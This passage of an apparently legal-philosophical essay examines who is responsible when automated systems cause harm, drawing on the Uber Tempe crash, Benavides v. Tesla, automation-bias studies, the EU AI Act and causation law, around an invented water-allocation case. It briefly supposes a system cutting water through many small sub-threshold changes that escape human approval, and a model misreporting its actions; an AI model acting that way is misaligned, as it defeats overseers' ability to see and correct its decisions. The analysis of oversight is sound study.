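Hiring three more overseers would allow 30 seconds per decision, but they would probably miss the problem too, because each decision was acceptable by itself and the harm came from their combined effect. Asking people to check more decisions does not help if nobody shows them that combined effect.

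The authority's managers, unlike the overseer, meet every part of the test for responsibility. They had a duty to the district. Their own rule about changes of 5 points shows they understood that a person should decide on large cuts. They could have asked for the running total at any time, and seeing it would have given them a reason to step in.

OpenAI's failure to monitor its test before the Hugging Face break-in also meets the standard for responsibility, because the company was running the test, had an early warning, and had tools that could have raised the alarm in time.

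### The moral crumple zone

Investigators often blame the overseer anyway and look no further. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that is built to collapse in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human takes the blame for a system they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

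One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators believed it was shut and reduced the flow of emergency cooling water, which made the accident much worse. Much of the blame went to them. Their mistake was serious, but anyone who trusted the light would probably have made it.

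In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), the legal scholar Marta Bo quotes Elish's finding that airline pilots remained the focus of responsibility even as automated systems took over more of the flying. Bo sees the same mismatch in some accidents involving self-driving cars.

The crumple zone idea is easy to overuse, because operators are sometimes badly at fault and the label does not show that they are innocent. One has to ask how much control they had and whether anyone else with control escaped blame. The answers differ in two car crashes.

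### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car running the company's own automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to supervise the system. The NTSB, the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. She looked up about one second before the impact. The agency concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

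The same investigation found many faults in the car and the company. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or "other". Each time, it treated her as a new object and discarded the record of where she had been. It could not account for pedestrians outside a crossing, although Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and operators had reported meeting such pedestrians.

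The system detected the imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in such an emergency, in case the alarm was false, and to rely on the operator to take over. If hard braking could no longer prevent a crash, the system would not brake hard just to reduce the impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking to avoid possible interference between radar signals. According to Fortune (2019), less than five months before the crash Uber had cut its crews from two operators to one, and the unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan.

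The NTSB described Vasquez's distraction as a typical effect of "automation complacency", the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that nearly always works. Uber had tools for checking on its operators but seldom used them, and the agency listed this weak oversight as a contributing factor in the crash. But the NTSB does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages.

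Prosecutors treated the operator and the company differently. In March 2019 the county attorney who reviewed the case said there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash.

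Vasquez does not fully fit Elish's description, because she had real control. She could have braked or steered, and her job was to watch the road. Her omission meets all the conditions for blame, and so does Uber's. People who watch reliable machines are known to stop paying attention, yet Uber removed the second person from the car and disabled its automatic braking while depending on the one person left. Vasquez deserved some of the blame, but she was the only one held criminally responsible.

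### The driver's share in Benavides v. Tesla

A civil jury in Florida reached a different result. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo using Autopilot, which steers the car and controls its speed but requires the driver to pay attention. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle, which struck the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

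McGee did not deny that he had pressed the accelerator, overriding Autopilot's limit of 45 mph on that kind of road, and he accepted that watching the road was his responsibility. Both sides agreed that he was better placed than Tesla to prevent the crash in the last five seconds. Tesla argued from these facts that he was the only cause of the crash.

In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom refused to accept this without a trial. Her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out the evidence a jury could consider. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked vehicle, but it gave McGee no audible warning of them and never braked. The owner's manual told drivers to use the steering feature only on highways and limited-access roads, but Tesla let them switch it on anywhere,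 including this country road.

Tesla's records also showed that McGee misused Autopilot. In three months, the system had locked him out 23 times for inattention, and he would often pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and carry on. Tesla did not significantly restrict his access, although it had reason to know that he was not supervising the car.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible and McGee 67 percent. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the jury awarded $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of making up for a loss. The compensation awards are Tesla's share of a total of about $129 million. McGee had settled separately. The more blame a jury puts on the driver, the less the manufacturer has to pay, so putting too much blame on the nearest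 human also hurts victims.

Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Business groups backed Tesla in July with the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They argue that the victims' case rested on three features the car lacked: a block on using Autopilot outside suitable areas, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. They say that none of these was standard in 2019 and that the braking feature might have made cars stop for imaginary dangers. They add that a company that installs one safety feature should not have to pay damages for leaving out others, or it may install none. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

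The argument about braking has some force, because one of the victims' own experts had not concluded that the emergency brakes should have come on. The argument about attention is weaker, because Tesla was already measuring McGee's inattention and locking him out for it, and making the lockout harder to evade would have needed no new technology. Marketing may also have mattered to the jury. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* suggested before the trial that jurors might be more willing to blame the designers when a company sells a system as the start of an autonomous future. Tesla had told viewers in a commercial that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons".

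### Whether people can oversee automated systems

The drivers in both crashes were looking for or at a phone, but experiments suggest that conscientious overseers also fail to catch a system's errors. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight. Some also had help from a computer that was usually right. When the computer failed to report a problem, these students noticed it 59 percent of the time, against 97 percent for students who had only the gauges. When its recommendation was wrong, they followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though their gauges showed the mistake.

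Experience helps people resist wrong suggestions from AI, but not enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
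|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Even the most experienced group of doctors was right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The doctors had the scan in front of them and judged one case at a time, which is much easier than watching a system for ten weeks in case something goes wrong.

Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024) and found that, on average, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two alone. But where people alone were better than the system, the combination tended to beat both. An overseer is therefore most useful for judgments that people make well, such as whether a district can survive another dry month, and least useful for adding up thousands of small changes.

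The legal and policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He found that most depend on abilities people have not been shown to have. He also argues that these policies do harm, because an official can defend a poor system by saying that a person has the final word, and the agency and vendor can then blame that person when the system fails.

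Green would put the burden on institutions. Before using an algorithm, a public agency would have to justify it and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan. For the water authority, this might have meant testing in a simulation whether an overseer could detect a slow run of cuts. The test would have cost little, and the overseer would very likely have failed it.

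A person who can stop a system is useful even if they miss most of its errors, as long as nobody treats their presence as proof that the system is safe. Green's critique does not refute this, but it weakens the inference from "a human was watching" to "the human should have noticed".

### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act takes account of some of this research. It divides oversight duties for "high-risk" systems between the provider (called the vendor here) and the deployer.

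Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The design must enable overseers to understand what the system can and cannot do, spot signs of malfunction, remain aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop it. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, so a stop button is not enough if nobody is trained or allowed to use it. The deployer must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk.

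None of these duties applies yet. In 2026 EU legislators postponed their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields, such as recruitment and critical infrastructure. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, they postponed it from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Even after that, the water case might fall outside them. The Act's list covers AI used as a "safety component" in supplying water, meaning something that protects the infrastructure or people's safety, such as a water-pressure monitor. A system that shares out water to minimise economic loss is arguably not a safety component, so the Act might not class it as high-risk even though it could cut the district's water by 30 points.

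Where the Act applies, it will help show who had which duty, and so who is responsible for the omission. If the overseer's screen left out the running total, the provider would have to explain how anyone could have overseen the system effectively. If the total was on a page that nobody had taught the overseer to open, the deployer would have to answer for the training.

### Meaningful human control

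Having somebody present is clearly not enough for control, but it is harder to say what would be. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it a philosophical definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), using two conditions they call tracking and tracing.

A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. It meets the tracing condition if its actions can be traced to at least one person, involved in its design or use, who understands what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does.

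On this definition, people can have control over a system that nobody is watching, if it reliably responds to the right reasons and somebody who understands it takes responsibility for it. They can also lack control even when an overseer is ready to stop the system. Tempe is a fair example of this, because the car did not respond to a person crossing the road, which was an obvious reason to slow down.

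The water system fails the tracking condition because it followed the wording of the approval rule without responding to the reason for it. It probably fails the tracing condition too, because the overseer could not see how the cuts were adding up, and no manager seems to have understood that the cuts could add up.

It is hard to decide whose reasons should count. The authority asked for the lowest economic loss, and the system may have tracked that reason very well by taking water from a poor district. The farmers had different reasons. If only the reasons of designers and users count, a system can be under full human control and still treat everyone else unfairly. This kind of control makes it easier to find someone to hold responsible, but it does not make the decision a good one.

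### Command responsibility

Under the doctrine of command responsibility in international criminal law, a military commander can be guilty of war crimes that subordinates committed, even without ordering them. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, requires that the commander had effective control over the forces, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. The crimes must also have resulted from the commander's failure to exercise proper control.

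These conditions closely resemble the general test for a culpable omission. Because the test for commanders includes what they "should have known", they cannot protect themselves by not asking. The Statute sets a higher bar for holding civilian superiors responsible. They must have known of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. A head of the water authority who never asked for the totals might be responsible under the military standard but not under the civilian one.

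In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (2026), Michael Scharf and Isabelle Bazzy propose that courts treat military AI systems as "digital subordinates". A commander's duty to train subordinates would become a duty to test the system and correct its errors, and the duty to intervene would become a duty to monitor it and be able to override it. Discipline would fall on the humans involved, since nobody can discipline software. Commanders would also have to seek out information about the system instead of accepting its recommendations. Scharf and Bazzy prefer this to strict liability, which would make people liable for the harm even if they had taken care.

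The main example is Lavender, a system the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza to identify suspected militants. According to reports by +972 Magazine and Local Call, it marked as many as 37,000 men, with an error rate of about 10 percent. One of their sources, whom Bo quotes, said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike. The Israeli military has disputed these accounts. If they are accurate, a commander would have known that roughly one in ten targets was mistaken, though not which ones. That seems to meet a "should have known" standard.

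Alessandra Spadaro's *A Weapon Is No Subordinate* (2023) makes the legal objection that command responsibility concerns crimes by people under a commander's authority, and that a machine cannot commit a crime because it has no guilty mind. Scharf and Bazzy accept that AI lacks intent. They also say that the systems they discuss do not decide autonomously, since a human still approves each strike. Their proposal therefore fits decision aids better than agents that act alone, the case that most needs an account of responsibility for failing to act.

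Bo expects that as people's work shrinks to supervision, prosecutions will increasingly concern what people failed to do. But she doubts that making the commander ultimately responsible will close the accountability gap, as many writers hope. Programmers, data labelers, and those who test and review weapons all shape what a system does, so a court that looks only at the commander may repeat the mistake investigators made with pilots. She adds that if nobody can reconstruct how a system reached its output, it may be impossible to establish what caused the harm.

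Scharf and Bazzy propose counting developers and procurement officers as commanders too. This spreads responsibility more widely, but it stretches the doctrine. A commander is responsible because he can give orders to his troops, whereas a developer who handed over a system two years ago may have no power to stop it. It seems better to hold developers responsible for what they built and what they failed to disclose, and to keep the idea of command for those who can still intervene. The doctrine's most useful lesson for civilian systems is the duty to find out, which can apply without treating software as a soldier.

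### When the design hid the problem

A developer might still argue that somebody else had the last chance to prevent the harm. The developer would claim that the overseer's failure to stop the system was a superseding cause, the legal term for an event that breaks the link between an earlier wrong and the eventual harm.

An overseer's failure to act does not relieve the developer of responsibility if the system's design caused that failure. An omission is culpable only if the person knew or had reason to know that they should act, and a developer who hid the signs deprived the overseer of that knowledge. The overseer's inaction is then a predictable effect of the developer's choice. At Three Mile Island, a misleading light led to reactor damage through its effect on the operators, so their conduct did not break the causal link between the light and the damage.

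If the overseer also had independent reasons to act, the overseer and the manufacturer can both be responsible. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida took this view in Benavides, noting that an act can be a legal cause of an injury without being the only cause or even the main one. McGee could have seen the danger by looking up. The jury assigned two thirds of the responsibility to him and one third to Tesla.

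The business groups' strongest argument against the verdict is that manufacturers should not have to warn people of obvious risks, such as the risk of driving without looking. That argument would not help a developer in this position, because even the most attentive overseer cannot see a running total that appears on no screen.

In the water case, the vendor built the screens, so the question mainly concerns the vendor. It would also concern the developer if the model gave misleading reports of what it was doing, or if the developer knew the model tended to split large changes into small ones and did not tell the vendor. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose that courts use an AI system's safety architecture as evidence of whether the people behind it took enough care. Under that approach, a court would look at what the overseer could see and who decided to leave out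 the rest.

Most of the responsibility would pass from the developer to the overseer and the authority if the developer had disclosed the problem and provided a working alarm, and the overseer had understood the warning and deliberately let the cuts continue. Even then, the developer would have to show that the alarm reached someone with the time and power to act on it. An overseer who had nine seconds for each decision might not have had enough time.

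## Tracing migration and unrest back to an automated decision

The water authority was at fault for leaving the running total uncapped, but a court would make it pay only if the people who lost money could show that this fault caused their losses. Those losses came during a drought and resulted partly from the decisions of people who had nothing to do with the system.

Legal responsibility very often depends on linking a specific event to a specific harm, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*. Lawyers usually ask whether the harm would have happened anyway, and then whether the link is close enough to justify making the defendant pay.

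### The but-for test

In Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital (1969), a night watchman drank tea laced with arsenic. The hospital's duty doctor declined to see him and told him to go home, where he died. The hospital had been negligent, but his widow lost her case because he would have died even if the doctor had treated him. Under what English lawyers call the but-for test, a defendant is liable only if the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's wrong.

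The test compares what happened with a counterfactual, and in the water case the choice of counterfactual decides the answer.

| Compared with | Expected departures | Extra departures | Share of the 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A normal year | 1,500 | 4,500 | 75% |
| The same drought under the old allocation | 4,000 | 2,000 | 33% |

The drought caused most of the rise in departures, although a newspaper could truthfully report that they reached four times their normal level after the system cut the water. A court would compare actual departures with the number expected in the same drought without the defendant's wrong, so its baseline would be 2,000.

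Even 2,000 may overstate the number of moves the authority's fault caused. The fault was to let large cuts go through without a person deciding on them, and in a drought a person might well have approved some cuts. Suppose an official asked in the second week would have allowed 15 of the 30 points, and departures rise in proportion to the cuts. Then 5,000 people would have left anyway, and the fault caused only 1,000 moves. If the official would have approved all 30, the fault caused none. The authority's lawyers therefore have a reason to argue that a human would have made the same cuts, although they would then have to defend those cuts on their merits in front of the farmers.

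Another district may have kept its orchards and its people because it received the water this one lost, so the region as a whole might have seen fewer departures than under the old allocation. That matters a great deal when judging whether the system made a good decision. It does little to help the authority in court, because a defendant cannot normally offset the harm it did to the claimant with benefits to other people.

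### Two thousand moves and no proven victim

If the old allocation is the right comparison, the cuts caused about 2,000 of the 6,000 departures, but nobody knows which ones. The chance that the cuts caused a randomly chosen migrant to leave is about one in three, and a civil court requires more than one in two. All 6,000 could therefore sue and lose, even if everyone accepts that the authority caused about 2,000 of the departures.

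American courts have faced this problem in cases about drugs and chemicals. In 1995 a federal appeals court, deciding the Daubert litigation over a morning-sickness drug, required statistical evidence that the drug had more than doubled the risk of birth defects. If the increase is smaller, most of the injured children would have been injured anyway. The cuts multiplied departures by 1.5, which is below that threshold.

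The epidemiologist Sander Greenland (1999) criticised this use of the doubling rule because an exposure can also harm people who would have fallen ill anyway, by making them ill sooner. Likewise, some of the 4,000 who would have left in any case may have left months earlier because of the cuts, and sold their land at a worse time. A migrant could sue for the cost of leaving early, but would still have to prove it.

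Migrants can also use evidence about their own circumstances instead of relying on the average for everyone who left. Suppose that 1,500 of those who left had farmed land that depended entirely on the canal, and that only 500 of them would have left anyway under the old allocation. The chance that the cuts caused the move is then two in three for each of these farmers, and all 1,500 could win. For the other 4,500 migrants, the chance falls to 22 percent. The authority would then pay 500 people it did not displace, while 1,000 people it did displace would get nothing.

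Courts and scholars have tried several alternatives to the all-or-nothing rule. One is proportional liability, under which the authority would pay each migrant a third of their loss. Relocation cost 10 million, or about 1,667 per person if the 6,000 shared it evenly, so each would receive about 556 and the authority would pay 3.3 million. That is the right total, and it gives the authority a sensible incentive to take care. But two thirds of the money would go to people who would have moved anyway, while those displaced by the cuts would bear two thirds of their own costs.

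English law has come close to this in asbestos cases. In Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services (2002), workers who had breathed asbestos at several firms developed mesothelioma, a cancer, and scientists could not determine which firm's dust had caused it. The House of Lords allowed them to claim from any employer that had materially increased the risk. Four years later, in Barker v Corus, it limited each employer's liability to its share of the risk, but Parliament reversed that for mesothelioma within months. Judges have been reluctant to extend the rule much beyond asbestos.

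In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that gives guidance on how English law applies to new technology, published a legal statement on AI harms, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, reports that they suggested courts might relax the usual test where an AI system is too opaque for anyone to establish what would otherwise have happened. This seems unlikely to help the migrants, because nobody can find out why a particular family left, and being able to read every line of the software would not make that easier.

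The statement also discusses a rule that lets a claimant recover from a party whose negligence "materially contributed" to the damage, even if that negligence was not a but-for cause by itself. According to Mandagere, the rule applies only where several wrongdoers together caused damage that would not have happened without them. It could stop the authority and the vendor from each avoiding liability by blaming the other, but it does not address the drought's role because it covers only wrongdoers.

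Another approach treats the lost chance of a better outcome as the injury, so a migrant would claim for the lost chance of staying. In Gregg v Scott (2005), a doctor's delay in diagnosing cancer had cut a patient's estimated chance of surviving ten years from 42 to 25 percent, and the House of Lords refused the patient damages by three votes to two. Many American states allow such claims against doctors. English courts allow them for financial loss if the chance depended on what a third party would have done, but claimants must prove on the balance of probabilities what they themselves would have done. Staying or leaving was the migrant's own decision, so the exception does not apply.

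Market-share liability, which California's Supreme Court adopted in Sindell v Abbott Laboratories (1980), deals with a different kind of doubt. The drug DES had clearly harmed women whose mothers took it in pregnancy, but the women could not tell which company had made the pills. The court allowed them to recover damages from each manufacturer according to its share of sales. In the water case, everyone knows whose system made the cuts, but the rule might help if several authorities' systems drained the same river and nobody could tell which one had emptied a particular well.

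### The dispute over Syria

The estimate of 4,000 is assumed in this invented case, but in a real case experts would argue about it for years, as they have over Syria.

A severe drought hit northeast Syria between 2006 and 2009, and the uprising that became a civil war began in 2011. *Climate Change in the Fertile Crescent and Implications of the Recent Syrian Drought* (2015), by Colin Kelley and colleagues, argues that human influence on the climate had made such a severe drought more than twice as likely, that the drought displaced as many as 1.5 million people, and that their arrival on the edges of Syria's cities added to the strains behind the unrest.

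Selby, Dahi and colleagues (2017) examined each of these links in *Climate change and the Syrian civil war revisited*. They agreed that the drought was extreme in the northeast, where one weather station received only 12 percent of its average rainfall in the winter of 2007–08. But they found no convincing long-term drying trend behind it, and most of western Syria had normal or good rain over the same three years. Dara'a, the provincial town where by most accounts the uprising took hold, received close to its average.

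Selby and colleagues traced the figure of 1.5 million to one short news report quoting one Syrian official, and think he probably meant the number of people affected by the drought, which the UN put at 1.3 million. The most widely used official estimate was that 40,000 to 60,000 families had moved. People had been leaving the northeast for years before the drought, so they argue that the relevant number is "excess migration", the departures during the drought minus the average before it.

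They then asked how much of the excess was due to the drought, since other things had also gone wrong. In May 2008 the government removed fuel subsidies, and the price of fuel rose by 342 percent overnight. A year later it removed fertiliser subsidies, and prices rose by 200 to 450 percent. A late frost also damaged the 2008 wheat crop. Most wheat in the worst-hit province was irrigated, so it should have depended less on rain than on the cost of running the pumps. They concluded that economic policy probably drove out more people than the drought did.

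The evidence linking migration to unrest was even weaker. By their rough calculation, excess migration from the northeast accounted for 4 to 12 percent of the growth of Syria's cities between 2003 and 2010, whereas Kelley's team had implied that drought migration accounted for about half. One of the researchers also conducted 32 interviews with Syrian refugees in Jordan, and only one interview included a claim that migrants from the northeast had joined the early protests. None of the 13 demands that local notables in Dara'a put to the government in March 2011 concerned drought or migrants, although one was for cheaper fuel.

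Thirty-two interviews in refugee camps and towns cannot establish what happened across a country. Selby and colleagues also placed the burden of proof on those who claim a link, and they say they have not ruled out a role for the drought. Kelley's team replied that they had only called climate "one of many contributing factors" and that nothing in the critique refuted this, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Climate change and the war in the Syria*. They may be right, but a contribution of unknown size is almost impossible to disprove, and a court could not apply the but-for test to it.

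Most later work goes against the simple story. One exception is *Climatic Stress, Internal Migration, and Syrian Civil War Onset* (Ash and Obradovich, 2019), which used satellite images of lights at night to estimate where people were. Light faded under climatic stress during the drought, and Sunni Arab areas that had grown brighter between 2005 and 2010 had a higher risk of protest. Migrants may have moved to those areas and added to local grievances, but the areas could have grown brighter for other reasons, and night lights can't show who protested.

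By contrast, Eklund, Mohr and Dinc found a good deal of abandoned farmland in the northeast between 2001 and 2013 but no strong increase during or after drought years. People they spoke to described migration in both good and bad years. In *The Drought-Migration-Conflict Nexus*, von der Kammer, Dinc and Eklund (2025) likewise found that farmers kept working their land up to the uprising. Eklund (2026), in *Drylands as frontlines of adaptation*, reports that satellite studies show croplands had fully recovered by 2010, but she calls the evidence on the narrative's main claims inconclusive. Some researchers date the drought to 2007–2009 and others to 2006–2011, according to *The Syrian Climate Migration Conflict Nexus*, an annotated bibliography of 25 articles.

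Most of this would help a water authority's lawyers, since it shows how easily people overstate the chain from dry fields to riots. The alternative explanation, that governments displaced people by changing who could afford to farm, should help them less. Kaveh Madani, who directs the UN University's water institute (UNU-INWEH), drew that lesson in a statement calling on governments to "fix the systems that decide who gets water and who goes thirsty", and the system in the water case is one of these.

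### Effect sizes elsewhere

Outside Syria, water shortage is also linked to migration, but the average effect is modest. *Ebb and Flow* (2021), a World Bank study by Esha Zaveri and colleagues, attributed about 10 percent of the rise in migration within countries between 1970 and 2000 to water deficits. Roman Hoffmann and colleagues (2020) pooled 30 country-level studies and found that when environmental conditions worsened by one standard deviation, migration rose by about 0.02 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much something typically varies.

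Individual places can differ widely from these averages. The review *The impacts of climate change on violent conflict risk* points out that the poorest people often cannot afford to leave, so a shortage may leave them stuck where they are. A farming district that loses 30 points of its water in ten weeks is an unusually severe case, and the effect there could be far larger than the average.

Marshall Burke, Solomon Hsiang and Edward Miguel (2015) combined 55 studies and estimated that each standard deviation of extra heat raises conflict between groups by about 11 percent. If that is right, roughly one in ten conflicts in unusually hot periods would not have happened without the extra heat. That share is far below the one in two that a court requires, and the estimate is for heat, which affects people in ways that an empty canal does not. Halvard Buhaug and 25 other researchers (2014) had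 already objected that an earlier review by the same team selected and combined studies badly, and that the research as a whole was inconclusive.

Katharine Mach and colleagues (2019) surveyed 11 experts from different sides of this debate. The experts estimated that climate had influenced between 3 and 20 percent of the risk of armed conflict within countries over the past century. They ranked poverty, weak government and inequality between groups as more important.

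Few studies isolate the step from migration to rioting, which matters most in the water case. Rikhil Bhavnani and Bethany Lacina (2015) did so for India by studying migration caused by bad weather elsewhere. This migration increased riots where people arrived, but less so where the local population was politically aligned with the national government. Andrew Linke and colleagues (2018) conducted a survey in Kenya and found that people who had moved because of drought were more often victims of violence than others, and no more likely to support it.

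So migration can lead to riots, but whether it does depends heavily on local politics. Because a riot is a single event, the result of the but-for test also depends on how many newcomers it would have taken to start one. If the town would have stayed calm with 4,000 newcomers, then the authority's decision, which displaced the other 2,000 through the cuts, was a but-for cause of all 15 million in damage. If 4,000 would have been enough, the decision caused none of the damage, or only whatever the extra people added. A judge could not determine from the studies described here which was true of a particular town in a particular year.

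### The scope of the risk

Even if the claimants prove that the riot would not have happened without the cuts, a court would still ask whether the riot was the sort of harm that made the authority's conduct wrong.

Lord Hoffmann gave a well-known example in 1996. A mountaineer worries about his knee, and a doctor carelessly tells him it is fit. He goes on an expedition he would otherwise have avoided and suffers an injury unconnected with the knee. The doctor's mistake is a but-for cause of the injury, but she is not liable, because her job was to protect him from the dangers of a bad knee.

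The UK Supreme Court applied the same idea in Meadows v Khan (2021). A woman had asked her doctor whether she carried the gene for haemophilia, and the doctor wrongly led her to believe she did not. Her son was born with haemophilia and, by coincidence, autism. With correct advice she would have ended the pregnancy, so the doctor's error was a but-for cause of the costs of both conditions. The court awarded £1.4 million for the haemophilia rather than £9 million for both conditions, because the advice had concerned only the haemophilia gene.

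The water authority's responsibility depends largely on why it required a human to approve changes of 5 points or more. The obvious reason is that a large cut can ruin farmers, so somebody should consider them first. If that was the reason, lost harvests fall squarely within the risk the rule was meant to address, and the costs of people who had to leave probably do too. Riot damage in another town seems to fall outside that risk, but this could change if the authority's files showed that it had introduced the rule after an earlier cut sent thousands of people into the same town.

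Foreseeability also limits how far liability extends, but less than one might expect here, because an expert who has read the research on Syria can foresee almost anything in general terms.

### When other people choose

Between the authority's fault and the burning shops stand the choices of the system, the migrants and the rioters.

Of the events that might break the chain of causation, the system's choice is the easiest to deal with. Mandagere reports that the UK taskforce's statement compares an autonomous AI to a child. A child's limited autonomy does not usually break the chain between a careless adult and the harm, even when the child acts deliberately. An authority that put the system in charge of the gates could hardly treat the system's decision as an independent event.

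The migrants had more freedom, but the water cuts gave them a reason to go. In The Oropesa (1943), a collision at sea badly damaged a ship, and its captain set out in a lifeboat to consult the captain of the other vessel. The lifeboat capsized and several men drowned. The Court of Appeal held that the captain's decision did not break the chain of causation, because it was a natural response to the danger the collision had created. Leaving a farm that no longer has water is also a natural response, though a family that sold up after one bad week might have more trouble proving that the cuts caused its move.

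Rioters are different because they commit crimes, and a careless water policy doesn't force anyone to riot. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued in *Causation in the Law* (1959) that a free, deliberate and informed act by another person normally breaks the chain of causation, because people treat such an act as a new starting point for responsibility. The authority would therefore say that the owners of burnt shops should sue the rioters who burnt them.

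The best authority for the shopkeepers is Home Office v Dorset Yacht (1970). Seven boys from a borstal, a prison school for young offenders, were camping on an island, supervised by three officers. The officers went to bed, and the boys stole a yacht and damaged another while trying to escape. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could be liable to the owners of the damaged yacht, even though the boys had acted deliberately. Lord Reid reasoned that a careless defendant can still be liable for harm done by another person if that person's act was the "very likely" result of the carelessness.

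One could argue that although every rioter chooses freely, some people will predictably riot when a town is under enough strain. Similarly, some drivers will certainly crash this weekend, though nobody knows which ones. The rioters' freedom then seems a poor excuse for whoever created the strain.

The argument fails on the facts of the water case. The officers had custody of the boys and knew their criminal records, but the authority had no control over anyone in the town. English courts have since treated that control as essential in most cases. In Smith v Littlewoods (1987), a Scottish case, the House of Lords refused to hold the owners of an empty cinema liable when vandals started a fire that spread to neighbouring properties, because the owners had no reason to expect it. The research also suggests that 2,000 extra arrivals would make unrest somewhat more likely in towns where local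 politics are already bad, which falls short of showing that unrest is a "very likely" result.

There is also a moral reason to be cautious about making public bodies pay for riots that follow migration, because they would then have a financial reason to treat migrants as a hazard and keep them away from towns. The authority can still deserve criticism for adding to the strain without having to pay for what the rioters did.

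### Losing money without losing property

Pure economic loss is financial loss that does not result from injury to the claimant's own body or property. Most of the losses in the water case may be of this kind, and English and American courts usually refuse to compensate such losses in negligence claims.

Spartan Steel v Martin (1973) shows how courts limit which losses can be recovered. Contractors carelessly cut the cable that supplied a factory with electricity. The factory recovered £368 for metal that spoiled in the furnace and £400 for the lost profit on that batch. It recovered nothing for the £1,767 it would have made on four further batches while the power was off, although the same careless act caused that loss too.

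The usual justification is a fear of unlimited liability, which the American judge Benjamin Cardozo described in 1931 as liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Physical damage is usually limited in extent, while financial losses spread from the farmer to the seed merchant to the merchant's landlord. Many of these losses are also gains for someone else. When 6,000 people leave the district, shops elsewhere gain the customers its shops lose. Businesses can also often insure against interruptions or cover them in contracts.

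In 2019, California's Supreme Court ruled on the Southern California Gas Leak Cases. A leak from a gas storage facility had led thousands of residents to leave their homes for months, and local businesses sued for the trade they lost. The court rejected their claims, citing the difficulty of drawing a line between those who could recover such losses and those who could not, although nobody doubted that the residents' departure had hurt the businesses.

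These reasons are weaker for the farmers themselves. There are 30,000 people in the district, the authority knows where they are, and they have no substitute for the river. In Perre v Apand (1999), Australia's High Court allowed a claim by growers in a similar position. A company had supplied diseased seed potatoes to one farm. Neighbouring growers had healthy crops, but state rules barred them from a valuable market because they were too close to the outbreak. The court stressed that the company could tell who would suffer and that the growers had no way to protect themselves.

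English law is stricter, and mainly allows recovery where the defendant took on responsibility for the claimant's finances. This principle comes from Hedley Byrne v Heller (1964), a case about a careless bank reference. If the authority had assured farmers in spring that their deliveries were safe, and they had planted because of that assurance, they might fit this exception. American courts have also let commercial fishermen recover lost catches after oil spills. French law has no general bar, and limits such claims by requiring the loss to be certain and direct.

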